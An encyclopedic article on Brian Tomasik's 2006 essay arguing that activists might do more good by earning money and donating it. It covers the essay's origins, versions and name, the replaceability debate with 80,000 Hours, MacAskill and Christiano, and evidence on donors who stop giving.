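# Brian Tomasik's "Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money"

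## What the essay claims and where it came from

*Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* (2006) is an essay on career choice by Brian Tomasik, an American researcher who writes about reducing suffering. He first published it on his website while an undergraduate at Swarthmore College. Tomasik claims that a person who wants to improve the world may do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of helping others that do the most good, took up the idea some years later, and its members now call it earning to give.

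### The thesis and its terms

Tomasik was writing against a common view among activists that nonprofit work is "doing good" and corporate work is "selling out". He thinks this view ignores the people who apply for a charity job and don't get it. In his example, Alice and ten others apply to be campaign coordinator for an advocacy group, and Alice gets the job. If she hadn't taken it, someone else would have done good work in it too, so her own contribution is only the amount by which she outperforms that person. Donations work differently, because most people give away little of what they earn. If Alice had joined a law firm and donated half her pay, the person who would otherwise have had that job would probably have kept the money. Her gift therefore adds to the charity's budget and lets it hire people it could not have afforded. The argument depends on there being many people willing to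 do a charity's work but few willing to fund it. Tomasik does not offer this as advice for everyone, and the current version allows that some people should clearly work on a problem themselves.

Debate over the essay uses a few specific terms, some of them from economics. Earning to give means choosing a job largely for its pay in order to donate a large share of the income. For example, a programmer might join a software company for the salary and give half of it to charity. Direct work means doing the charitable, research or campaigning work oneself, such as vaccinating children at a charity's clinic rather than donating to cover a nurse's wages. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. A driver who stops to help a stranded motorist ten minutes before the tow truck arrives has saved her only ten minutes.

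Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job if this person had not taken it. In *Earning to Give Transcript*, Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the effective altruism movement, asks whether another doctor would have worked a given doctor's emergency room shifts and treated the same injuries. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. A student who spends Saturday at an animal shelter instead of working in a shop gives up the $100 she could have earned, and a charity worker who would have donated heavily from a better-paid job gives up those donations. Comparative advantage is being better suited to one role, relative to other roles, than other people are. If one flatmate cooks far better than the other but cleans only slightly better, the household does best when she cooks and he cleans.

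### From pizza sales to Microsoft

In an appendix, Tomasik recalls how he came to this view. Between 2001 and 2005 he belonged to a high school club, Youth Ending Hunger, which raised money by selling lollipops, bagels and pizza. Pizza raised the most, about $150 a sale. Each sale required getting approval for a hallway table, publicising the date, ordering the food, leaving class early and serving for an hour, with three to five people helping. He estimates that this took at least five to seven hours of volunteers' time, excluding the accounting, so the club raised at most $30 an hour. A friend's father probably earned about $100 an hour, and Tomasik often wondered why the club didn't ask him to donate an hour and a half's pay. The father might have refused, but a person who earns the money himself doesn't need someone else to agree to donate it.

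At this stage Tomasik still expected to become an activist or a policy analyst, as he told Robert Wiblin in *Interview with Brian Tomasik* (2012); a speech by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader in late 2000 had drawn him to social causes. He thought of replaceability in December 2004, when he heard that a friend had quit a corporation because the friend thought it evil. In the summer of 2005 he read the philosopher Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which argues that people in rich countries ought to give far more to relieve distant suffering, and he saw how much good money could do. He also remembers an optimistic estimate that spending $500 on certain HIV-prevention programmes could save a life. Around the same time he came across a 2004 remark by Jack Norris, co-founder of the advocacy group Vegan Outreach. Norris complained that many activists regard money as evil, and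 said that someone in an unrelated job who pays for the movement's leaflets does a great deal for animals.

The conclusion also suited Tomasik. He had assumed he was obliged to work for an activist organisation, although he loved mathematics more, and he was glad to learn that he might not have to choose between them. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it as carefully as we would if he had disliked the conclusion.

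Tomasik acted on this idea himself. According to the list of career plans in *What I wanted to be when I grew up* (2018), in his first year of college he was considering investment banking, quantitative finance, actuarial work and law, all as ways to earn and donate. By his third year he preferred graduate study in machine learning followed by a startup, which he expected to be less stressful than finance. Others then convinced him, despite his reluctance, that he would earn more even in the long run by starting work immediately. From 2009 to 2013 he was a software engineer at Microsoft, where he worked on ranking search results for Bing. Microsoft matched employees' donations up to $12,000 a year, and he told Wiblin that he used the full match each year on gifts to Vegan Outreach and The Humane League. He lived frugally and split what remained after taxes and expenses between stocks and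 a donor-advised fund, an account that gives a tax deduction when money is paid in and can later pay out only to charities.

Tomasik left his job after four years, although he had enjoyed the work. He left partly because he had too many questions to study before he could tell where donations would do the most good, and partly because people kept telling him his writing and thinking were good enough to be his comparative advantage. He later added that he also left because there seemed to be more money for effective altruist research than a few years earlier, which gave a new institute a better chance of becoming established. In 2013 he co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. His departure is consistent with the essay's reasoning, which implies that if donors become more plentiful, an additional researcher becomes more valuable relative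 to an additional donor.

### The versions of the text

The essay went through several forms, and it matters which one a quotation comes from. Tomasik wrote "Choosing a Utilitarian Career" in December 2005 and a shorter piece, "Utilitarian Career Choice", which he describes as more pedantic, in 2006. That year the philosopher David Pearce encouraged him to put his essays online and gave him a website, which Tomasik called Utilitarian Essays and later Essays on Reducing Suffering. At first he published there under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst. *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* also dates from 2006.

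The text now online is much later than the original. A copy saved in February 2021 gives 2006 as the year of first publication and 8 November 2019 as the date of the last nontrivial update. Its table of nonprofit salaries uses figures from around 2014, and Tomasik dates some of his remarks to 2015. The phrase "earning to give", which appears throughout, also suggests revision, since nobody used it for this idea before 2012.

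Without an archived copy of the 2006 page, the closest dated evidence of the early argument is *Making Money and Making Change Not Mutually Exclusive*, an editorial Tomasik wrote for Swarthmore's student newspaper, *The Phoenix*, on 20 September 2007. It already contains the core of the case. Tomasik argued that because charities have limited budgets, a graduate who becomes a policy researcher at Oxfam keeps someone else out of the post. If the graduate instead becomes a consultant, banker or corporate lawyer and lives frugally, the donations might pay for two or three new Oxfam researchers within several years. He applied the same reasoning to independent activism, persuading the rich to give, and academic research, and wrote that in each case the reader should ask whether earning money and paying others to do the work would achieve more.

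In the editorial, Tomasik already made an exception for unusual talent. A fundraiser only slightly better than the next candidate might bring in millions of extra dollars over time, and a gifted medical researcher might justify taking grant money from colleagues. He also warned readers that people tend to think themselves above average. The editorial does not discuss how wages respond to a new applicant, what a charity's employees might have donated in other jobs, or causes that lack good people more than they lack money, all of which the present page covers. These omissions are weak evidence that his views changed, because a newspaper column has little room for qualifications. A note he attached to the editorial in March 2014 is clearer evidence. He wrote that he no longer fully agreed with the editorial, mainly because he had come to doubt that jobs were as replaceable as he had suggested.

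### Who had the idea first

Tomasik's reputation as the originator comes largely from one blog post. In *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012), Kaufman called the 2006 essay the oldest formulation he could find and asked readers whether he was missing anything. The Effective Altruism Forum's biography, *Brian Tomasik*, more firmly describes the essay as the first explicit articulation of the argument, but it cites Kaufman's post as its source, so it isn't independent evidence. Readers sent Kaufman earlier examples, which he added over the following year.

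The oldest is a sermon, "The Use of Money", by John Wesley, the eighteenth-century founder of Methodism. Wesley urged his hearers to gain all they could, save all they could by avoiding needless spending, and give all they could. Kaufman writes in *History of Earning to Give III* (2013) that Wesley lived on £28 a year from 1731 until his death in 1791 and gave away the rest, while his income rose from £30 to £1,400. Dominic Roser, in *John Wesley: The Use of Money*, thinks the sermon may be the nearest thing to effective altruism written before Singer. But ResourceUMC, a Methodist church resource, cautions in *John Wesley on giving* that Wesley was not justifying the aggressive pursuit of wealth. His three rules also cover only what a Christian should do with money, not whether someone who already works for the poor should go into trade because it pays better.

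Peter Unger came much closer in his 1996 book *Living High and Letting Die*, in a passage that a reader sent to Kaufman. Unger imagines a senior law professor who could leave her university for a corporate firm, earn far more and donate most of it to save children's lives. He thinks it is seriously wrong for many such professors to stay where they are, and he says much the same about many economists, mathematicians and natural scientists. He also thinks young philosophers should look for better-paid fields. Like Tomasik, Unger wants people to change careers so they can give more, but his professor would give up work she enjoys, while Tomasik's activist would give up work that helps people. Because Unger is asking how much a person must sacrifice, he never needs to compare the good done by a charity worker with the good done by a donor.

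Someone put that comparison to Singer in a letter of about 1998, which Kaufman published in *History of Earning to Give II* (2013). The writer, a recent graduate in Berkeley who lived on about $20 a month, was volunteering for Food First, a world hunger charity. The writer asked whether to take a job at Chase Manhattan if a small part of the six-figure salary could pay someone else to do the volunteer work. Singer answered yes, provided the writer was strong enough not to become like the other bankers. Kaufman thought that neither of them had raised replaceability, and credited Tomasik's essay with the earliest discussion of it that he had found. The letter does mention a replacement, but the donation would pay for that person, whereas Alice's replacement would have had the job without any donation.

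Economists have long had a version of the puzzle as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI whom Tomasik quotes, retells it in *Money: The Unit of Caring*. A lawyer spends an hour serving at a soup kitchen, when he could have worked an extra hour at the office and paid someone to serve there for five. The puzzle illustrates comparative advantage, and Yudkowsky concludes that the lawyer should donate the pay from some of his office hours, even if he needs the soup kitchen to stay motivated. But the lawyer already has a lucrative job and is deciding how to use a spare hour, while Tomasik asks about the earlier choice of which job to take.

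Gordon Irlam, a software engineer who also ran a small charitable foundation, combined replaceability with a choice between a charity career and a lucrative one, which none of these writers did. His essay *Making a difference*, last updated on 13 January 2004, predates Tomasik's by about two years and undercuts Kaufman's claim of priority. Irlam observes that anyone who becomes a youth counsellor must subtract the good that the next best candidate would have done, and that this candidate then displaces someone else, and so on. He applies the point to Médecins Sans Frontières. If the charity has more qualified applicants than posts, joining it changes little, while a large donation lets it send staff it otherwise could not. For people whose skills employers value but their cause has little use for, Irlam recommends taking a well-paid job that does the cause no harm and giving much of the income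 to an organisation that works on it. He was sure that they would achieve more this way.

So Tomasik was not the first to combine these ideas, though his account of his influences does not mention Irlam. The recommendation takes up one paragraph of Irlam's long discussion of how people bring about change. Tomasik made it his main subject, addressed it to activists who would find it distasteful, compared charity salaries with corporate ones, and kept revising the essay as objections came in. He says that he reached the argument on his own, while acknowledging Norris, and that many people seem to have developed the same idea independently, including at least three friends who had already chosen the same path for similar reasons.

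### The name

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours began promoting the idea in 2011 under the name "professional philanthropy". In *Professional Philanthropy* (2012), a post of 15 August, Kaufman objected that people took this to mean already having a fortune and giving it away as a full-time job, when the point was to choose a job for what one could donate from it. He asked for a better name. Tomasik proposed "Earning to Give" or "Earning to Donate" on a mailing list, and within four days participants had settled on the first. Niel Bowerman, another member of the movement, independently came up with "earn to donate". Kaufman liked the new name because it was short, explained itself and had no other use that he knew of, though he noticed that it left no good word for a person who does it. In February 2013 a co-founder of 80,000 Hours used "earn to give" in *Wall St charity and saving the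 world* (2013), a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, and by the end of that month Kaufman considered the name settled.

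## Would someone else have done the job?

Tomasik's case rests on the claims that a charity job is largely replaceable and that a large donation is not. The claim about donations is easier to defend. According to *The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours post, the top fifth of spenders give away about 0.4% of what they spend, so a banker who donates half her pay gives far more than whoever would otherwise have had her job. Another donor might have covered the charity's costs, as Tomasik admits about grants to projects, but her replacement at the bank almost certainly wouldn't have. The claim about the charity job has been harder to defend because it depends on how charities hire, how they set pay and how much applicants differ.

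### Alice and the ten other applicants

Tomasik begins with charities that have fixed budgets and pay fixed salaries, so the number of posts can't change. Suppose Alice would do 9 units of good in a year as campaign coordinator and the runner-up would do 8. Hiring Alice instead of the runner-up then adds 1 unit.

He points out that this is usually not quite right, since the runner-up may well find a job at another charity. He imagines that all the charities in a sector agree on one ranking of applicants and hire from the top until the posts run out. Say there are three posts, and without Alice they go to people who would do 10, 8 and 5 units of good. If Alice would do 9 units, she takes a post and the person who would do 5 misses out. The total rises from 23 to 27, so Alice adds 4 units, because she displaces the weakest hire in the sector and not her own runner-up. Charity work looks better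 in this model than in the simple story about Alice. Tomasik thinks the model makes it look slightly too good, because someone more capable than the weakest hire may be the one who leaves, and a talented applicant may cost more, which leaves her employer less to spend on other staff.

The model also assumes that the displaced applicant goes on to do nothing of value. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours, argues that if the applicant cares about the same problems, he will do something else that helps, and Alice should get credit for freeing him. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, objects that there may be only a hundred good posts, which would leave the applicant with nowhere useful to go. Todd accepts this but adds that the applicant could still earn to give.

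The best two applicants for a job may differ widely in ability even when hundreds of people apply. In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Wiblin argues that the gap between them depends on how ability varies among applicants. If most applicants are about equally able, the best two out of several hundred will be close. If a few are far better than everyone else, the gap between first and second can be wider than the gap between two average applicants. Todd's impression is that hiring at the organisations he knows is often like this, and he thinks the best candidate might do twice as much good as the marginal one. In that case, at least half of the good she appears to do would not have happened without her. Todd is generalising from a small group of unusual employers, but Tomasik has no measurements to support his view either.

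### When wages can move

In Tomasik's last model, charities can also change what they pay. When one more person enters a labour market, wages fall slightly. Employers hire a few more people because labour is cheaper, and some existing workers leave because the pay is lower. The size of each response depends on its elasticity, which is the percentage change in labour demanded or supplied when the wage changes by one per cent.

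Call the elasticity of demand e_d and the elasticity of supply e_s, and treat both as positive numbers. Suppose that L people work in the market and that the newcomer pushes wages down by a small fraction p. Employers add e_d × p × L jobs, while e_s × p × L workers leave. The market balances when the new jobs equal the newcomer minus the leavers:

e_d × p × L = 1 − e_s × p × L

It follows that p × L = 1/(e_s + e_d), so the newcomer adds e_d/(e_s + e_d) jobs.

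A fraction of a job is an average over possible outcomes. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, a newcomer lowers the market wage from $15.01 to $15.00. If there is an even chance that this leads an employer to hire one more person, the newcomer adds half a job on average.

The same reasoning applies to a donor who pays for one more job at the going wage. Her money raises wages slightly, so some of it goes to higher pay instead of more staff, and she adds e_s/(e_s + e_d) of a job. The two fractions always sum to one.

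| Labour market | e_d | e_s | Jobs one more worker adds | Jobs one more donated salary adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of posts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed wage budget | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fixed wage budget, workers who leave easily | 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Employer hires everyone good enough | very large | 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 |

A charity with a fixed wage budget can employ about 1% more people if it pays each person 1% less, so its demand for labor has an elasticity of one. Tomasik applies this model to the new worker but not to the donor. Applying it to both would show that a donated salary creates more work than an extra worker does only where workers respond to pay more readily than employers do.

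Tomasik and 80,000 Hours disagree about how readily charity workers leave when pay drops. Tomasik expects supply to be elastic in "grunt" positions, since people who could do such work anywhere will leave if the pay drops. The economic analysis at 80,000 Hours suggests the opposite for the sector as a whole. People who badly want to work for a charity will accept lower pay, so a newcomer probably adds more than half a job. In banking and consultancy, where workers can easily move to other industries, the figure is probably below half. If that is right, charity workers are less replaceable than bankers, which counts against the essay's case for earning money instead.

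Nobody has good measurements of this. The same analysis cites two studies of nurses. One estimates the elasticity of supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other at 0.1. If the wage budget is fixed, one more nurse adds about a fifth of a job at the highest figure and about nine-tenths at the lowest. Estimates for a whole profession would be different.

The model also fails where pay can't fall or the number of posts can't rise. Britain trains a roughly fixed number of barristers each year, so one more applicant doesn't increase the number. Charity jobs would be similar if far more people wanted them at the going wage than charities could employ. Alice's ten rivals don't show this, because people apply for many jobs at once. Todd puts the usual acceptance rate at between 1% and 10%, so eleven applicants for one post is normal even when most of them will find work elsewhere.

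### Kuhn's objection and the retraction at 80,000 Hours

Some employers don't have a fixed number of posts to fill. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who earn to give. He says it hires every qualified person it can find, so someone who joins adds to its staff instead of displacing another applicant. Kuhn was arguing against using replaceability to excuse work in harmful industries. But as Aaron Tucker wrote in a comment on the post, if firms can't find enough good people, the best charities probably can't either.

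Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, replied to Kuhn by asking how Jane Street had set its hiring threshold. A firm wants to hire anyone who will make it money, and traders make less as trading gets more crowded. Firms should therefore slowly raise their standards as people enter finance and lower them as people leave, so someone who joins Jane Street may prevent another person from being hired elsewhere in the sector later on. Kuhn had also argued that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out what would have happened otherwise. Christiano thought that, without knowing this, one should use the elasticities rather than assume that one more applicant means one more worker.

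Christiano had already worked through a series of models, each meant to be less naive than the last. In the first, a person counts everything she does at work as her own achievement. In the next, she counts only her donations, since someone else would have done the work. Then she accounts for elasticities. After that, Christiano follows the worker she displaces, who takes another job and displaces someone else, and so on through the economy. In the last model, her choice matters mainly because she will accept less money for work she thinks is good, which slightly changes what people in general will work for. He suggests that donations are similar: if she funds a project, others may stop funding it, and her gift instead changes what people in general will pay for. Christiano wasn't sure that the later models were sound. If they are, gifts are partly replaceable too, and Tomasik's contrast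 between gifts and jobs is only a difference of degree.

Todd also replied to Kuhn, estimating that one more applicant in an ordinary labour market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. He denied that 80,000 Hours had ever told people their direct effect in a harmful career was zero. In 2015 he took some of this back in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, admitting that the organisation had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. He apologised because he feared the advice had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including his own.

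Todd still thought that money donated by someone earning to give very likely wouldn't have gone to charity otherwise, because few people give away 30% or more of their income. But he now considered replaceability a relatively weak argument for earning to give. He thought it mattered more that some people are unusually good at making money and that a donor can switch to whichever cause is most pressing.

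Tomasik had retreated about as far a year earlier. In his March 2014 note, he doubted that jobs were so replaceable, but he still advised people considering low-level nonprofit careers to earn money instead if they could make large sums in an industry that does no damage. Those nonprofit jobs are roughly the "grunt" positions for which his wage model predicts the most replacement.

By 2020 Todd guessed that supply and demand reduce a worker's impact by about half on average. He thought this mattered less than the choice of organisation, because organisations differ in impact by much more than a factor of two.

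### Sophie and the forty-fold difference

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) defends a conclusion much like Tomasik's and quantifies it. He imagines a graduate called Sophie with two job offers. She could work for a charity as a doctor in the developing world for an average of $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 on average, donate two-thirds of it, and live on the same $50,000.

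MacAskill gives four reasons for Sophie to take the lucrative job:

- Her $100,000 a year pays for two charity workers, one to replace her and one more.
- She can send the money to the best charity she knows of, whereas she is unlikely to get a job at the best one. MacAskill cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median programme.
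- If she changes her mind over the next 30 years about which cause matters most, she can redirect her donations more easily than she could change careers.
- Someone else would do most of her charity work. If Sophie would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, she adds only one.

He then combines some of these in a guess that he calls conservative. He assumes that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done there would have happened anyway. The two workers would do 20 times as much good as one worker at the ordinary charity. Sophie would have added only half of one worker's good by working there, so her donations would do 40 times as much good as her work.

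So replaceability accounts for only a factor of two. Without it, Sophie still does 20 times as much good by donating. Of that 20, a factor of ten comes from the assumption that a donor can choose the best charity and a worker can't. If the best charity offers Sophie a job, that factor disappears and her advantage as a donor falls from 40 times to 4 times.

Even the factor of two may be illusory. Suppose half of Sophie's work would have happened anyway because the next applicant is half as good as she is. The people her donations hire will presumably also be about half as good. Or suppose half would have happened anyway because wages adjust and the two elasticities are equal. Then each salary she donates adds only half a job. In both cases her donations also do half as much good, so at equally good charities donating does twice as much good as working, which is the ratio of the $100,000 she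 can give to the $50,000 she would cost. Replaceability favors donating much more strongly when the next applicant is nearly as good, as in the example of ten lives and nine.

### Earning money at a harmful company

If someone else would have done much of the good a charity worker does, the same is true of much of the work at a harmful company. Tomasik thinks that a person who joins a slightly harmful employer is responsible for only part of the harm, but for enough of it that she should presumably avoid the worst industries. In the version of the essay saved in 2021, he singles out military companies and companies that help speed up AI or other risky technologies. He warns that the effects of working there may cancel much of the good that the donations do. This matters for anyone who works at an AI company in order to fund research on AI risk. If the company hires everyone who is good enough,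 the employee isn't taking someone else's place, so nearly all of her contribution to faster AI is additional.

MacAskill goes further. His Weak Claim is that earning to give in a "morally innocuous" career, such as engineering or actuarial work, is typically better than working for a charity. His Strong Claim is that a morally controversial career is often better still, if it pays more. He counts careers such as those in petrochemicals, the arms industry and some parts of finance as controversial, but excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing and child trafficking.

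MacAskill responds to the obvious objection, that a person may not harm some people to help others, by arguing that Sophie might harm nobody on balance. If she refuses a job as a petrochemical engineer, someone else will take it and add at least as much carbon dioxide to the air. If she accepts, the climate is no worse off and the recipients of her donations are better off, so everyone affected has reason to want her to accept. He compares her to Jim, a character in an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would have died anyway.

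This reply works only if replacement is complete. If one more engineer adds even a third of a job to the industry, somewhat more oil gets produced and some people are worse off. MacAskill has a second defence for such cases, which he illustrates with a trader whose speculation on wheat hurts the poor. The trader foresees the harm but doesn't intend it, just as a pilot who bombs a munitions factory foresees civilian deaths but doesn't intend them. MacAskill thinks the job can be justified if the donations do much more good than the trading does harm. This defence depends mostly on the size of the donations, and replaceability only reduces the harm they must outweigh.

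Another objection concerns integrity. Williams describes George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thinks George's convictions still give him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill grants this, but says many graduates have no such convictions about oil or finance, and others hold them by mistake. A campaigner may dislike oil companies only because they damage the climate. If so, she should welcome a job that lets her pay for more climate work than she could do herself. MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

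In *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, a critic named Mills says that the double life drove Engels to depression and illness. Mills also objects that the replaceability argument depends on there always being bankers. Todd and his colleague Seb Farquhar reply that someone might abolish the job, for example by campaigning against banking, but that a well-paid person might do more by funding several campaigners.

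Other critics doubt that MacAskill can rule out working as a hit man. In *If you want to do the most good*, a 2015 blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a contributor argues that replaceability sets no moral limit, since a drug dealer can also say that someone worse would have taken his place. MacAskill had suggested that a morally sensitive person couldn't bring herself to do such work, and that it would disgrace the idea of earning to give. The contributor answers that people who do terrible things often think of themselves as good, and that bankers had a poor reputation too. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that the acts themselves differ, because a hit man violates someone's rights, while a law-abiding trader at most contributes indirectly to harm. She responds with the case of ten killers who each give the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill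 him on its own. Chappell's distinction does separate most finance jobs from murder, but it depends on a view about rights that isn't part of the replaceability argument.

MacAskill later took a more restrictive position. In 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, he and his co-authors write that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to choose a career whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the benefits seem larger. They think people overestimate those benefits and overlook the damage to their own character and their movement's reputation. They also expect that a person can usually find a harmless job that is almost as good. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill used him in 2013 as a test that any objection to harmful careers must pass, but the later article treats him as an exception for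 emergencies.

The later article also considers a finance worker who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to the Against Malaria Foundation. The authors value that gift as highly as $4 million handed to random Americans, and they cite a rough estimate that a finance worker costs the rest of the economy about $70,000 a year. By these figures, the benefits are more than 50 times the harm, even before fully allowing for replaceability. The authors don't consider this decisive, because they think it may take a ratio of about 100 to override ordinary moral rules. Below that, they ask whether the worker is deceiving or exploiting anyone. They accept a hedge fund trader who wins money from rich investors, since the investors know the risks, but not a salesman who hides the risks of a mortgage from a family that can't afford it, whatever he does with his commission.

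## What a donated salary buys, and when direct work does more

Whether a well-paid job is worth its harms, or worth giving up charity work for, depends mostly on how much good the donations do. Tomasik calculated this in two ways in his 2007 editorial. In the first, the Oxfam example, the graduate has $175,000 a year left to give after taxes and living costs. If that pays for two or three researchers, each costs between $58,000 and $88,000 a year.

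The second calculation covers a whole career. A donor who gives $200,000 a year for 45 years gives $9 million in total. The Fred Hollows Foundation, an eye-care charity, claimed to prevent one case of blindness for every $25, so her donations would prevent 360,000 cases. A nonprofit employee who gives $30,000 a year over the same period would prevent 54,000.

But Tomasik's sum compares only the two people's donations and leaves out whatever good the nonprofit employee does in 45 years of work. To match the donor, that work would have to do as much good as preventing another 306,000 cases of blindness, or 6,800 a year. Tomasik did say that his figures were only a minimum for other careers to beat. That minimum depends on the estimate of $25 per case prevented, which he called too low to be believable in his March 2014 note. He added that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had not made the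 foundation one of its top picks. If preventing a case really costs $250, the nonprofit work has to do only as much good as preventing 680 cases a year.

### The full price of a hire

In the revised essay on his site Reducing Suffering, Tomasik presents hiring as more expensive. He lists nonprofit salaries from around 2014, ranging from about $25,000 for an administrative assistant at the animal rights group PETA to $118,000 for a senior legal adviser at Human Rights Watch. Employers also pay 7.65% in payroll taxes, and each new employee adds slightly to office and administrative costs. These extra costs are small compared with what the person might have done for the cause in another job.

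Tomasik's example is Nick Cooney, an animal advocate. He supposes that Cooney earns $25,000 a year at an animal charity, but would otherwise earn far more and give $75,000 a year to such charities. Employing him therefore costs the cause $100,000 a year. A donor who gives $90,000 and thinks she has paid for three charity workers may not have covered the full cost of one. Tomasik thinks Cooney is unusual, since most people who could earn a lot would not donate much of it, and working for a charity at low pay is their way of giving.

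Even a hire who would never have donated might have done useful work elsewhere. Suppose organisation X pays Bob $40,000. He produces 1.3 units of value there, but without that job he would have produced 1 unit at organisation Y for $30,000. Y uses the money it saved to hire Chris, who is less productive than Bob and would otherwise have done nothing for charity.

| | Bob | Chris | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
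| X does not hire Bob | 1.0 at Y | 0 | 1.0 |
| X hires Bob | 1.3 at X | 0.6 at Y | 1.9 |

The $40,000 has bought 0.9 units, at about $44,000 each. It would have bought the full 1.3 units that Bob produces, at about $31,000 each, only if Chris were as good as Bob. If Y could find nobody to replace Bob, X's money would have bought just 0.3 units, at about $133,000 each, although Y would still have its $30,000. So the cost per unit depends heavily on how many capable people are waiting for a job.

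Christiano (2013) raised a more general difficulty in a set of draft notes. A talented young person might expect to earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology, apparently enough to employ several researchers for life. But if equally able people can also earn $20 million, it is unclear why they would work as researchers for a fraction of that. Christiano suspects that the donor has overestimated her earnings or underestimated how hard the research is. Good researchers do often accept low pay, but usually because they love the work, so a donor has to offer them work they would love.

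In Tomasik's basic model, a donor must pay her replacements roughly what they earn now. Suppose she does 10 units of good a year as a researcher and could instead earn $200,000 to give away. If people who earn $100,000 would each do 6 units in her place, she can hire two of them and get 12, so she should take the lucrative job. If they would each do only 4, she would get 8 and should stay in research. Her salary and ability aren't enough to decide the question, because a more able person is also more expensive to replace. MacAskill's forty-fold estimate leaves this out, since it assumes that $50,000 hires someone as good as a graduate who could earn $150,000.

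Earning can still do more than direct work in this model. A donor might not mind 80-hour weeks that other people would refuse, or she might care about a cause whose other supporters will accept low pay but won't donate. Tomasik has the second case in mind. Christiano thought this case common but less compelling than the others, because people who don't care much about the particular project tend to do it well only when the job is narrowly defined. He concluded that effective altruists were undervaluing direct work, and that most should prefer it unless they were especially suited to a high-paying career.

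### Keeping options open, and keeping the money

Tomasik's second argument for earning is that money remains useful if its owner changes her mind about which cause matters most. MacAskill also used this argument in Sophie's case. Business experience is flexible too. Tomasik writes that charities would love to hire former McKinsey consultants, while McKinsey may be wary of a former animal activist.

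Christiano agrees that money is flexible, but points out that people find better causes because somebody does the research, not just by waiting. A donor who plans to save until the answer is clearer is relying on other people to do that work, and she might do more good by joining them.

The same flexibility lets a donor spend the money on herself. Tomasik recommends living frugally, except for things a career requires, such as decent clothes for an investment banker. A donor who doubts she can resist her colleagues' lifestyle can lock money into a donor-advised fund as she earns it, though she then can't use it to start a company.

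Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities for life, has some evidence on how long people keep giving. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59% of members record a donation in their first year and about 30% do so after five years. Members don't have to record their gifts, so Whitfield's team surveyed people who had recorded nothing for 2023. Of the 48 who replied, 28 had given. But about nine in ten had not replied, and when the team wrote again to 50 of them, all six who gave a figure said they had donated nothing to highly effective charities that year. Whitfield estimates from this that about 40% of members gave to such charities in 2023. A later report, Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, puts the dropout rate higher than before, though members who stay give more over time.

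In Whitfield's model, the average member records the equivalent of about ten years' donations over a 35-year working life. If the donor in Tomasik's editorial gave for the same share of her career, her $9 million would fall to about $2.7 million. She might do better than the average member, though. Members who record gifts average about $8,500 a year, so most of them, unlike her, probably didn't choose their jobs in order to donate.

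*Empirical data on value drift* (2018) covers a small sample of more committed people, 38 whom a member of the effective altruism movement had met in his first year in it. Sixteen of them devoted roughly 50% of their money or effort to doing good, and 22 devoted roughly 10%. Five years later, 9 of the first group and 8 of the second were still at about the same level. Most of those he talked to had been confident that they would stay altruistic, and many had since started work, moved, married or had children. The sample was drawn from his own acquaintances and included charity staff as well as donors, so the figures can't show that donors give up more often. But giving up is easier for a donor, who only has to cancel a payment, than for a charity worker, who has to find another job.

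It is hard to say who should earn to give, because Tomasik worries that less dedicated people will drift away from activism if they go into business, but he has also noticed that very dedicated people tend to be good at direct work.

### When direct work does more

The revised essay on Reducing Suffering makes several exceptions, the first for unusual talent. Tomasik thinks that some academics are perhaps 3, 5 or 20 times as productive as their colleagues, and that people who excel at something useful should do it regardless of pay. But by Christiano's reasoning, a researcher who is five times as good as her colleagues should still consider business if she would also be five times as good at that. The exception is strongest for talents that employers don't pay much for.

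Tomasik expects impressive projects to find funding eventually, as his own did. He admits that such projects mostly use money philanthropists would have given to something else.

Another exception concerns the effort and expense of getting other people to do the work. A donor has to find someone, decide whether to trust them, explain what she wants and check that they are doing it. If she pays them informally, she can't deduct the payments from her taxes. Tomasik suggests ways for a busy donor to supervise researchers, such as giving them a list of questions and listening to audio versions of their papers on the way to work. But he has found that people almost always do what they want to do, so he advises donors to pick organisations that already do good work instead of outsourcing their own pet projects. The exception therefore matters mainly to donors whose favourite project doesn't exist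 yet.

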